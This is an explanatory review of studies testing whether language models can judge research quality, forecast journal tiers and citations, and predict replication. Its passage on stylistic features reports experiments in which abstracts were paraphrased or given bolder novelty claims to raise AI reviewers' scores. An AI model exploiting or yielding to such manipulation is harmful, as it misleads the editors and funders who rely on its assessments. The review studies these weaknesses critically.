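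The gap between frontier and fine-tuned models is much smaller when they only have to compare two ideas. Gong and colleagues showed models 300 pairs of management pitches and asked which was better, a task where guessing gives 50%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.2 picked the pitch from the higher tier 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the four tier labels raised its score from 76.0% to 84.3%. The frontier models could therefore rank ideas fairly well, and much of what fine-tuning taught seems to have been where the study drew the lines between tiers.

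Gong and colleagues argue that better general models will not close the gap, because GPT-5.5 averaged only 31% to 32% across the eight fields and did no better with extended reasoning. They ran their last tests in May 2026, and considerably stronger models have come out since. The comparison between pairs also suggests that a few labelled examples in the prompt might help a great deal, but they gave none, arguing that examples would introduce differences in execution and writing.

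Training a model to reason before it answers did not work well either. Versions of Qwen3 trained this way by reinforcement learning reached 40.3% in management, well below the models trained to produce the label directly. The same general method did improve the citation judge of Tong and colleagues. Gong and colleagues suggest that judgments of this kind are hard to put into words. The tasks also differ, since Tong's model chose between two papers and this one placed a single pitch on a scale.

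### Editors and junior researchers

Management was the only field with human forecasters. The 48 experts, who were editors and editorial board members of management journals, rated eight pitches each, and 174 doctoral students and early-career researchers rated about 15 each.

| Forecaster in management | Correct | Pitches scored |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% | 120 |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% | 89 |
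| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% | 103 |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% | 120 |
| Average single expert | 36.2% | about 8 each |
| Average single junior researcher | 31.7% | about 15 each |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% | 120 |

The fine-tuned models' lead over the experts is too large to be chance. On the 89 pitches where the expert vote had a winner, two fine-tuned models combined got 56 right and the experts got 37. The models alone were right on 32 pitches, the experts alone on 13, and neither on 20. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 77.5% of the time, but nobody has shown how to know that in advance.

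But the experts worked under several handicaps. With about three ratings per pitch and four possible labels, votes often tied, and the study dropped the 31 tied pitches. The median expert spent about two minutes on each pitch. More importantly, the experts judged the quality of each idea by its novelty and usefulness, but the study scored their answers by where the article had appeared. An expert who rated an idea as weak was marked wrong if a top journal had published it. The fine-tuned model had been trained on 4,479 examples of how the study labelled pitches.

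More raters would probably have helped the expert panels a little. The junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch, and when Gong and colleagues drew random groups of juniors as small as the expert panels, the accuracy of the juniors' majority vote fell from 40.8% to 36.1%.

The experts also agreed very little with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.047. If raters used all four labels equally often, two of them would choose the same label for 25% of pitches by chance, and for 28.5% at a kappa of 0.047. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts a near miss as partial agreement, was 0.307. The experts thus shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but put the boundaries between labels in different places, much as the frontier models did. Because they did not share the same boundaries,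 a vote among them could not recover them.

Low agreement is normal in peer review. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies that found an average kappa of 0.17. They argue that journals turn these noisy opinions into a consistent ranking over thousands of decisions, and that a model can learn the ranking from the results. The fine-tuned models agreed with one another far more, with pairwise kappas of 0.50 to 0.60. That is weak evidence for a shared standard of quality, because they had all trained on the same labels.

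### Sorting by the model's confidence

A fine-tuned model gives each of the four labels a probability, and the highest probability is used as its confidence. All 24 models were more confident on average when they were right, while the experts' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. An editor could therefore act on the model's most confident forecasts and send the rest to human reviewers.

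Among the 10% of forecasts with the highest confidence, accuracy averaged 94.6% across fields and models. That is only 20 pitches per field for each model, or 12 in management, so larger groups give a steadier picture. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most confident quarter of forecasts was right 98% of the time in psychology and economics, but only 73% in management and 72% in political science. In every field, this quarter was more accurate than the model's forecasts overall. The gain was smallest in psychology, where the model was already right most of the time, and largest in public administration, where the most confident quarter was right 86% of the time.

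The ranking is more trustworthy than the probabilities. In management, the confidence of Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model in that field, differed from its accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points. Such poor calibration does not invalidate a ranking, but it would mislead an editor who read 90% confidence as a 90% chance.

Gong and colleagues propose using such forecasts both to fast-track and to reject. In management, rejection looks safer. Of the 16 pitches Qwen3-4B labelled limited, 14 came from the lowest tier, but only 24 of the 39 it labelled exceptional came from the top tier. They also report that when four fine-tuned models agreed on a pitch from a top journal, the models were right all 14 times. An editor cannot use that figure, because it covers only pitches already known to come from top journals.

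### What the models may have learned

Topic could explain much of the accuracy, because many of the lower-tier journals specialise. In psychology, the fair tier includes the Journal of Happiness Studies and Psychology of Women Quarterly, and the limited tier includes Ecopsychology and the Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology. A model that learned to label pitches about happiness as fair and pitches about infants as limited would score well without judging the quality of the ideas. Psychology, where such journals are common, had the highest accuracy.

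The economics results fit this explanation. The 30-billion-parameter model was right 97% of the time when it labelled an economics pitch fair and 91% of the time when it labelled one limited. These tiers include the Journal of Economic History, Agricultural Economics and Post-Soviet Affairs. The model was right only 64% of the time when it chose exceptional and 48% of the time when it chose strong. The top tier consists of five general journals, which publish on the same subjects as the journals just below them.

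Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues revealed the tiers, models without fine-tuning would have found them too. But such a model cannot know that this study placed happiness research in the "fair" tier. Another of their tests also counts against their reply. When a prompt defined the tiers by lists of leading journals, frontier models often named likely journals and matched the pitch to one by topic and style. The team treated this as leakage and left the prompt out of the main comparison. Fine-tuning on journal labels could teach models the same shortcut without any visible sign.

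A general ability to recognize good ideas should also carry over between fields. Models trained only on management averaged between 32.4% and 37.9% on the other seven fields, well above guessing but hardly better than a frontier model without this training, though standards may differ between fields. What the models learned does seem to last for some years. A Qwen model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 still scored 46.7% on the new ones, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on the older articles used the top label about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards.

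The pitches also contain more than an untested idea. The study describes them as free of methods, but Qwen3-235B was instructed to include the approach, and the published examples include a 2 × 2 experiment and a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. Qwen3-235B wrote each pitch from a finished article that journal reviewers had already helped improve, and it was told to keep the article's terminology and level of theoretical sophistication. Pitches for work that nobody has done yet have not had this help, so accuracy on them may be much lower.

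A model that had learned everything journals respond to would still be forecasting acceptance. The training data contain only published articles, so they do not show which journals rejected a paper or whether its authors tried a better one. *Deep Impact* (Brembs, Button and Munafò, 2013) reviewed evidence on citations, soundness of methods, expert ratings and retractions, and concluded that journal rank is a poor tool for assessing research. Gong and colleagues accept that tier is a proxy, and warn that their models may inherit a bias toward incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

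### Choosing and proposing research directions

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, study a model's judgment through the research it would choose to do. They reject citations and journal decisions as measures of taste because both reflect visibility and prestige more than quality. They took 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026 and gave eight models each paper's goal and findings with pairs of possible next steps. In each pair, the paper's authors had recommended one step, and the other came from the future-work section of a similar paper. Each of the 80 pairs appeared in both orders.

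Gemini 3 Pro chose the authors' direction in both orders for 67.5% of pairs, the highest share of any model, and Llama 4 Maverick did so for 45.0%, the lowest. Random guessing would give 25%. The models chose the other direction both times for 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs. At least four models did this on 24 of the 80 pairs, so the disagreements were not random. The models often favoured testing a method at larger scale or in new settings, while the authors wanted to apply it.

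In a pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so their score is not directly comparable with the strict score. Giving the models half credit for pairs where the order changed their answer puts them between 55% and 76%, roughly the human range. But the people answered only 23 of the pairs, and most had no degree above a bachelor's. Simply choosing the option whose text is more similar to the project description would have matched the authors on 80% of pairs and beaten every model. These results do not show whose choice was better. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that the alternative may have been the better project, and a future-work section is not a reliable record of what its authors did next.

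*IdeaTaste* uses the published record instead and has the models come up with the ideas. Each agent, a language model that can take a series of actions, searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote one research proposal. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, and the benchmark compared them with 11,566 papers from 2026. Another language model judged whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The human baseline came from scoring the 2026 papers against one another in the same way.

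The proposals reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Making a population of proposals up to 17 times larger barely helped. Some of the gap exists because a paper from August 2026 could respond to work from that spring, which the agents could not access. The six models were also not the strongest of their time.

*IdeaTaste* concludes that models find the right problems far more easily than the right approaches. The evidence is mixed, because human papers rarely share an approach either. In machine learning systems, 28.3% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, and 4.0% shared an approach. For proposals that Llama 4 Scout wrote without an assigned topic, the figures were 7.1% and 0.8%, so the model fell short of the human papers by about the same proportion on both.

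A proposal that matches no later paper could still be a good idea that researchers missed, so eleven reviewers rated 192 papers and proposals without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, the papers averaged 70.7 and the proposals 50.4. Proposals that matched no later paper averaged 46.6, which suggests that most were weak ideas. The reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as machine-written, which may have lowered the proposals' ratings. Anticipating researchers also turned out to be a different skill from proposing good work, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model but received the lowest ratings.

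## Scoring research quality, and how that differs from forecasting citations

Citation counts and journal tiers reflect how others received a paper, so researchers need papers graded by competent readers to test whether a model can judge quality. Most use the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise in which panels of academics grade the output of UK universities. Mike Thelwall, who studies research metrics at the University of Sheffield, has led much of this work, so many of the results below share the same articles and similar prompts.

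### The REF and its missing grades

For REF 2021, departments submitted what they considered their best work from 2014 to 2020. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025) report in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* that 1,120 experts, mostly senior professors, assessed the submissions. Two experts graded each article for originality, significance and rigour, on a scale from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world leading). The results guide the allocation of about £14 billion of research funding. The health and life sciences panels could see citation counts for the older papers. The counts played a minor part in the grading, but their use gives citations a small advantage in any comparison with those panels' grades.

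The REF deleted the individual grades and published only the share of each department's work at each level. Researchers therefore assign every article the average grade of the department that submitted it. If a department had 90% of its articles at 4* and 10% at 3*, all of them count as 3.9, including those graded 3*.

This substitution lowers every correlation. Suppose a model's scores are related to the departmental average only through the quality of each article. Then, for ordinary linear correlations,

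r(model, department) = r(model, article grade) × r(article grade, department)

The last term is the highest correlation a model could reach, even if it reproduced every grade exactly. *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT* reports that this maximum is 0.226 in Clinical Medicine and that ChatGPT reached 0.134 on 9,872 articles. Dividing 0.134 by 0.226 implies a correlation of about 0.59 with the article grades themselves.

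The corrected figure of 0.59 depends on the assumption behind the division. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, estimated the ceiling for each of the REF's 34 fields by drawing grades at random from the departments' published results. In many fields ChatGPT came very close to the ceiling, which would mean that it could rank articles almost perfectly from their abstracts. They find this implausible, and suggest that strong departments in some fields may be better at presenting their work in abstracts. If so, ChatGPT's scores partly reflect how well departments write their abstracts, and 0.59 is too high.

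### From abstract to score

Thelwall and his colleagues give the model a lightly reworded version of the REF's instructions to assessors, followed by "Score this article", the title and the abstract. The model writes a report that includes a grade, which a program extracts. They repeat the request in separate sessions, usually five times and sometimes 30, and average the grades.

The grades themselves are poor, because most models give nearly everything about 3*. The useful information is in the ranking, so the studies report rank correlations. Averaging helps because it brings out small differences. An article that gets 3* 25 times and 4* five times averages 3.17 and ranks above one that gets 3* every time. In all 16 of Thelwall and Mohammadi's tests, the average of five scores agreed better with the experts than a single score did. Averaging hardly helped Gemma 3 27B, an open model from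 Google, because it gave the same score all five times for 95.7% of articles, as Thelwall (2025) found in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* found that asking the model for the percentage chance of each grade made the ranking substantially worse, but using the probabilities it assigned internally to each grade made the ranking slightly better. Letting models reason at length before answering gave no clear advantage and took five to ten times as long. Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest that an abstract may contain too little to reason about.

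### Model scores and citations by field

Thelwall and Yaghi ran the first test across all 34 fields, with up to 200 articles in each. The correlations ranged from 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience to −0.12 in clinical medicine, with 0.08 in philosophy. They took articles only from the highest- and lowest-graded departments, which makes ranking easier than with a typical mix. The negative result in medicine did not hold in a sample about 50 times larger, where the correlation was 0.134.

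The fullest comparison with citations is Thelwall (2026), *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, which compared GPT-4o's scores for 107,212 articles with citation rates adjusted for field and year. The scores correlated positively with the departmental averages in 33 of the 34 fields. They did better than long-term citation rates in 21 fields and short-term rates in 26. The main exception was physics, where citations were clearly more useful. The advantage over short-term rates matters most in practice, because hiring committees often judge recent papers.

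GPT-5 mini did better still. When Thelwall averaged its scores over whole departments, they matched the REF results more closely than citations did in 31 of the 34 fields, with correlations as high as 0.905. Averaging cancels out many errors on individual articles, so a correlation this high supports using the scores to check department rankings, but it is much weaker evidence about any one paper. For individual articles, the average correlation was 0.285 for GPT-4o and 0.239 for Gemma 3 27B, before adjusting for the ceiling.

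The REF results were public before these models were trained, so leakage is possible, but a model would have to match an article to a department in one spreadsheet and the department to its results in another. Earlier tests also found that ChatGPT could rarely identify an article's journal or department from its title and abstract. A likelier problem is that the models are several years newer than the articles, so their training data may include commentary the panels never saw about the best-known articles.

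*Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) found that the model's scores also correlate positively with citation counts in every field it tested, and notes that citation rates correlate positively with the REF's article grades. A model could therefore match the experts partly by recognising the sort of paper that gets cited.

### Why the full paper has not helped

So far, models have not judged research quality better from the full text than from shorter inputs, although an assessor needs the whole paper to judge rigour. Thelwall's early comparison, *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, favoured the title and abstract, but it used a small set of one author's articles. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) used a better measure than the departmental proxy: the private ratings that a school at the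 University of Sheffield had given 58 of its own articles. They tested three models on the abstract, the full text and the text without references, and tested one of them on the PDF as well. All the correlations with the ratings were positive, and no input was consistently best. With 58 articles, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the full text.

More text mostly makes the scores more generous, and can make them too similar to rank the work. When the ChatGPT models were given abstracts, their average scores for an article went as low as 2.13, but with the full text none fell below 2.89. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a score of exactly 3 in response to 95.2% of requests that included the PDF. The same thing happened with the REF's impact case studies, in which universities describe the benefits of their research to society. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with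 ChatGPT* (2024) entered whole case studies five times each, and 99% got the top score every time, although the panels' average was 3.24.

Langfeldt and colleagues offer several explanations. Models may lose track of information in the middle of long documents or mistake criticisms of earlier work for faults in the paper itself. The abstract of a published article also summarises claims that reviewers have already checked. Researchers describe the importance of their own work favourably, which makes low grades hard to predict. In one case, a human reviewer thought the results would interest few people outside the study's location, while Gemini credited the study with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue".

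Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the scores are guesses, because a model can produce them almost as well without seeing the evidence. The reports that accompany the scores support this. Given only an abstract, ChatGPT criticised one study for omitting details of its sample and data coding that the full article provided.

### What raises the score of an abstract

An abstract's writing style may affect the grade a model gives it. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) measured the style of 99,277 abstracts from REF 2021 and compared it with ChatGPT's scores, averaged over three models, and with the departmental averages. One measure, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The table counts the fields with a statistically significant link.

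| Feature of the abstract | ChatGPT's scores | REF departmental averages |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to read (Flesch–Kincaid) | Higher in 23 fields, lower in 1 | Higher in 9, lower in 6 |
| More words in total | Higher in 22, lower in 7 | Higher in 3, lower in 12 |
| More syllables per word | Higher in 28 | Some link in 11 |

ChatGPT and the experts disagreed most over abstract length. In most fields ChatGPT gave longer abstracts higher scores, but where the experts' grades correlated with length at all, shorter abstracts usually had better grades. In Clinical Medicine, ChatGPT instead tended to give shorter abstracts higher scores (a correlation of −0.311), perhaps because medical journals often require abstracts in labelled sections. The disagreement over difficult prose was clearest in the humanities. In philosophy, abstracts that were harder to read tended to have lower expert grades (−0.112),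 while ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to abstracts with longer words (0.211).

In several biomedical, scientific and engineering fields, ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts that were harder to read, but those papers' citation rates were generally no higher and usually a little lower. Several earlier studies, one of them covering 4.3 million papers, had found that papers with longer or harder abstracts tended to have more citations. The results may differ because the REF articles are a selection of each department's best work. The evidence is therefore too mixed to conclude that difficult writing reduces citations.

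Some of the gap between ChatGPT and the experts comes from using departmental averages as a proxy for expert scores. In Clinical Medicine, the correlation with reading difficulty was 0.353 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.069 for the departmental averages. Dividing 0.069 by the ceiling of 0.226 gives about 0.31, close to ChatGPT's figure. Kousha and Thelwall expect the proxy to matter less than this suggests, because the gap remained when they used Thelwall's own grades for 500 individual articles in each of six health and life science fields. In Clinical Medicine, the correlation was 0.329 for ChatGPT and 0.124 for Thelwall's grades. But these are one person's grades, and Thelwall is not a specialist in any of the six fields. The differences in direction are firmer evidence, because the proxy can shrink a correlation but should not reverse it.

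Correlations like these do not show that changing the style would change the score. Difficult prose may be more common in technical research that deserves a high grade. The same doubt applies to claims of novelty, which Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* They searched for 282 phrases such as "the first attempt" and found at least one in 17.5% of abstracts. ChatGPT scored those abstracts between 0.080 and 0.106 of a grade higher, depending on the broad subject area. The difference is small, but most of ChatGPT's scores are also close together. Abstracts with such phrases also tended to rank higher with ChatGPT than under the REF proxy. Claims to be first are sometimes true, so part of the higher score may be deserved.

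Rewriting experiments test cause and effect, and Kousha and Thelwall review several. Kaneko (2026) repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 machine-learning manuscripts, using model reviewers' scores as feedback and trying to preserve the meaning. Three models then rated the full papers higher, although only the abstracts had changed. M. Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Bolder versions generally scored higher and cautious ones lower, though the size of the effect varied between the five models acting as reviewers. These are machine-learning papers, and the effect might differ in other fields, such as philosophy. But authors could easily raise their scores in the same way.

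Models also differ in the topics they score highly. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) used language models to score 73,489 articles from 15 life science journals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B tended to give above-median scores to articles on viruses, genes and cells, and below-median scores to those on patients, students and surveys. These gaps may reflect real differences in quality, which the study could not check without expert grades. But Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research, and two models that rank the same topics differently cannot both be unbiased. The favoured topics also changed when the models read the full text. An assessor who switched models, or moved from abstracts to full papers, would therefore unintentionally favour different kinds of research.

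### Experts who recommend papers

On the website H1 Connect, invited biomedical researchers recommend published articles and rate them good, very good or exceptional. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the site to compare models with individual experts and with citations. In the easier test, a model had to separate articles that at least three experts had recommended from articles in the same journal issues that no expert had recommended. GPT-5 got 68.5% right with instructions alone and at most 71.9% with examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on 7,625 labelled articles raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 64.6% to 84.0%. Always answering "recommended" would have scored 53%.

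The harder test asked models to predict the rating of articles that had a single recommendation. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini got 46.3% right and GPT-5 got 40.7% at best, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three ratings. As with journal tiers, the models could tell the extremes apart fairly easily but struggled to grade papers within a group of good ones. One expert's rating is also a noisy target, because a second expert would often have disagreed.

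Wu and colleagues then checked how strongly each set of judgements in the easier test correlated with citation rates adjusted for field and year. The experts' recommendations had the strongest correlation. The best model, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, had a rank-biserial correlation of 0.634, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.82. This means that if one article the model recommended and one it rejected were picked at random, the recommended one would have the higher adjusted citation rate about 82% of the time. Most models without fine-tuning had correlations below 0.4.

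The experts' lead is hard to interpret. A paper needs readers before three people can recommend it, and if it has no recommendations, perhaps no expert on the site read it. Recommendations may also bring a paper more citations. The experts' choices therefore partly reflect impact, and a model trained on them learns to forecast attention as well as quality. The REF panels are a better source of quality grades in this respect, because they had to grade every article that universities submitted.

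### Quality and impact without AI

People's judgments of a paper's quality are also an unreliable guide to its citations. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of these papers, and each rejected about half of those that the other accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had helped run the conference, estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. Among the accepted papers, scores had no correlation with later citations. Among the rejected papers published elsewhere, those with better scores received more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones.

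Part of this pattern comes from selection. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, so the scores varied too little to predict much, and noise in them would hide a weak link. The wider gap between scores also helps explain why Scientific Judge did so well on conference reviews, since its test compared only the best- and worst-rated submissions.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated. They suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, and that interesting results are also cited more. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Dougherty and Horne did not find that less replicable papers were cited more in their larger collection, so the pattern may not be general.

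Good work can go uncited. A study that disproves an earlier claim may end a line of research, leaving nobody to cite it. A study that improves medical practice may be used mainly by doctors who write no papers.

| | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | Sound work that many researchers build on | Sound work that few cite, such as a study that closes off a mistaken line of research |
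| **Low quality** | Weak work that attracts attention, such as a famous finding that does not replicate | Weak work that few people notice |

Even a perfect citation forecast would rank sound but rarely cited papers low and famous false findings near the top. A perfect quality score would rank both correctly, but a publisher could not use it to predict which of two sound papers people will read.

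The quality scores that current models produce from abstracts are far from perfect and would have some of the same errors as citation forecasts. Famous false findings often have confident abstracts that announce something new and don't reveal the error. ChatGPT's reports on retracted articles did not mention the retractions or the problems behind them, and other models mostly failed to identify high-profile retracted papers from their titles and abstracts. Models could also underrate sound work written in plain language, and survey research too if GPT-OSS-120B's low scores for it are a bias. The REF gives little evidence on weak papers, because departments submitted their best work.

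A model whose scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the true grades, the corrected figure for Clinical Medicine, would put about 30% of articles in the wrong half of the ranking, assuming both followed a normal distribution. A funder looking for neglected work might pick papers with a high quality score and a low citation forecast. But when both scores come from the same abstract, the quality score would be wrong for many of those papers.

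## Predicting which findings will replicate

Whether a finding replicates depends less on readers' opinions than a grade or citation count does. But replications are too slow and expensive to run for every study. Cheap, accurate forecasts would let funders save replications for important findings that are uncertain to replicate. The largest test of such forecasts is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded from 2019.

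The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives an overview of the results, which came out in April 2026. The Center, a nonprofit that promotes openness in research, was one of several teams that coordinated the work of 865 researchers. The researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to criminology. A claim is one statistical result, such as a link between two survey answers.

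Researchers tried to replicate 164 of the papers and succeeded for 49%, meaning that the new data showed a statistically significant effect with the same pattern. The 164 were not a random sample, because the choice depended partly on cost and on which researchers were available, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Few failures were due to small samples, since the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

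### Markets and structured discussion

Two SCORE teams collected forecasts from people on about 3,000 of the papers. Replication Markets ran surveys with rewards, followed by prediction markets. The repliCATS project, at the University of Melbourne, used group discussion. Each member read the paper and privately gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that the claim would replicate, with reasons. The group then saw and discussed everyone's estimates and reasons. Each member privately gave a second estimate, and a formula combined these into one probability. Members could therefore tell each other about flaws in a study before giving their final estimates, whereas traders who noticed a flaw could only bet.

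Replication Markets and repliCATS did about equally well. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared their forecasts with the results of 37 replications and found a median AUC of 0.76 for both. When each forecast was treated as a yes or a no, Replication Markets was right for 73% of the findings and repliCATS for 68%.

The Center's press release gives higher figures, 78% for Replication Markets and 76% for repliCATS, which it describes as the results of the best-performing metric for each. The preprint's ranges around the medians are 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and 59% to 78% for repliCATS, so the press release seems to have taken the top of each range and swapped the two teams. The medians are fairer, since nobody could have known beforehand which way of scoring or combining the forecasts would come out best. The differences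 also amount to only a few findings. Out of 37, 68% is 25 right answers, 73% is 27 and 78% is 29. A score of 27 out of 37 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 85%.

Accuracy also needs to be compared with the base rate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) used the repliCATS method on 100 claims from early social research on the pandemic, 29 of which had adequate replications. Participants with little experience of judging research were right on 69% of the claims and experienced ones on 61%. Always answering "will replicate" would have been right on 66%, because 19 of the 29 claims replicated. The forecasts were only weakly correlated with the outcomes, at 0.18 for the inexperienced group and 0.25 for the experienced group. The experienced participants had done much better on a statistics quiz but had no measurable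 advantage in forecasting.

Prediction markets have a longer record than language models at this task. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic experiments in social psychology and decision making, half of them with more than 1,000 citations. Students at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications. Researchers from outside the project had traded on the results in December 2019 and September 2020, each starting with $50.

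The average final price implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction of replication, the market was right about 18 of the 28 findings, while predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right about 16. A survey of the same people before trading began also got 18 right, with a correlation of 0.26. Pooled results from earlier markets were better, with a correlation of 0.58 and 73% of findings predicted correctly, though those traders were also too optimistic, by an average of 14 percentage points. With only 28 findings, the weaker result could be chance. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts can complement replications but cannot replace them.

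### The p-value as a rival forecaster

A simple rule based on a finding's p-value forecasts replication about as well as these markets. A p-value is the chance of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In the earlier market studies, 74% of the findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the significant findings with higher p-values.

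Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, turned this pattern into probabilities. They first estimated how large a field's true effects tend to be relative to the noise in its studies, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. For each p-value, they then worked out which true effects could have produced it and how likely each one was. The forecast is the chance that the replication will be significant in the same direction, averaged over those possible effects. The method uses only the numbers reported in the original studies and the rule that replicators used to choose their sample sizes.

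On 70 studies that also had market prices, the formula's forecast had a Brier score of 0.216, and the markets had 0.220. The formula did better in experimental economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better in social science (0.190 against 0.217), and the two tied in psychology at 0.243. The overall gap is too small to show that the formula is better. Still, traders who could read the papers, and who often knew the field, gained strikingly little from doing so.

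The same calculation explains why findings that barely reach significance so often fail to replicate. Suppose a study has a p-value of exactly 0.05 and its estimate equals the true effect. A replication of the same size is equally likely to land above or below the threshold, so its chance of success is about 50%. But chance has usually inflated an estimate that only just reaches significance, so the true effect is smaller and replication is less likely. For a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani estimate the chance of success at 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. For a p-value of 0.01, the figures are 40%, 37% and 23%. If journals select on the p-value alone, publication bias changes how many results with each p-value are published, but not their chance of replicating.

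A language model that receives the p-value along with the claim may predict replication better than chance just by using the p-value. To show that it can judge research, it would have to predict better than a formula like this one.

Even an excellent judge would make many errors because the outcomes are noisy. van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether a finding replicated. Some forecasts scored as wrong may therefore have been right about the underlying effect.

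### Machine forecasters in SCORE

Three other teams built automated systems. Pennsylvania State University developed Synthetic Markets, in which trading programs buy and sell contracts on whether a claim will replicate. The University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. The teams also used statistical models of a paper's features, networks of linked facts, and programs that break a paper's text down into the steps of its argument.

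*Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that none of the three systems could tell which claims would replicate, though they matched the overall spread of human judgments modestly well. One likely reason is that the teams designed the systems to predict expert assessments, because they had many of these and few replication results. A system that imitates experts who are right about 70% of the time repeats their mistakes and adds its own. It can also produce the right mix of high and low scores while giving the high ones to the wrong claims.

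*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested the Penn State approach with bots trained on 402 past replications. The bots are not language models. A program reduces each paper to 41 features, such as its statistical results, its authors' records and its journal's standing. Each bot represents one past study and buys contracts when a new paper's features are close enough to that study's. It buys "will replicate" if its study replicated and "will not replicate" if its study failed to.

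In April 2023 the team ran markets on 30 SCORE studies from six fields, before the studies' outcomes were public. In some markets the bots traded alone. In the hybrid markets, researchers from the relevant field traded alongside the bots for 12 hours, with $25 to invest in each study. Economics, sociology and psychology also had markets for people only. The scores below are calculated from the final prices.

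| Market | Studies | Called correctly | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 30 | 17 | 0.249 |
| Hybrid | 30 | 16 | 0.246 |
| Bots only, in the three fields with a people-only market | 15 | 8 | 0.262 |
| Hybrid, same three fields | 15 | 7 | 0.258 |
| People only, same three fields | 15 | 9 | 0.244 |

The bots' final prices all fell between 61 and 76 cents, so they forecast success for all 30 studies, 17 of which succeeded. Adding people to create hybrid markets widened the price range to 35 to 90 cents but hardly improved the forecasts. Chakravorti and colleagues are more positive about the hybrid markets because they had a lower mean absolute error than the bots in four of the six fields. But overconfident forecasts can score better on this measure, which is the average gap between price and outcome. Giving every study a 100% chance would have produced an error of 0.43, better than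 the hybrid markets' 0.45.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

SCORE's machine systems came from the early 2020s. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge, open to anyone with a newer method. Teams received a set of claims and estimated the probability that each would replicate. One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. Teams were given the sentence reporting each result, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value (0.006 for the goal-conflict claim). They also had hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. Each team could submit three sets of forecasts per round and was scored on its best set, which slightly overstates the teams' accuracy.

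The test is well protected against leakage because the first-round outcomes were not yet public when teams submitted their forecasts. The baseline is a Brier score of 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

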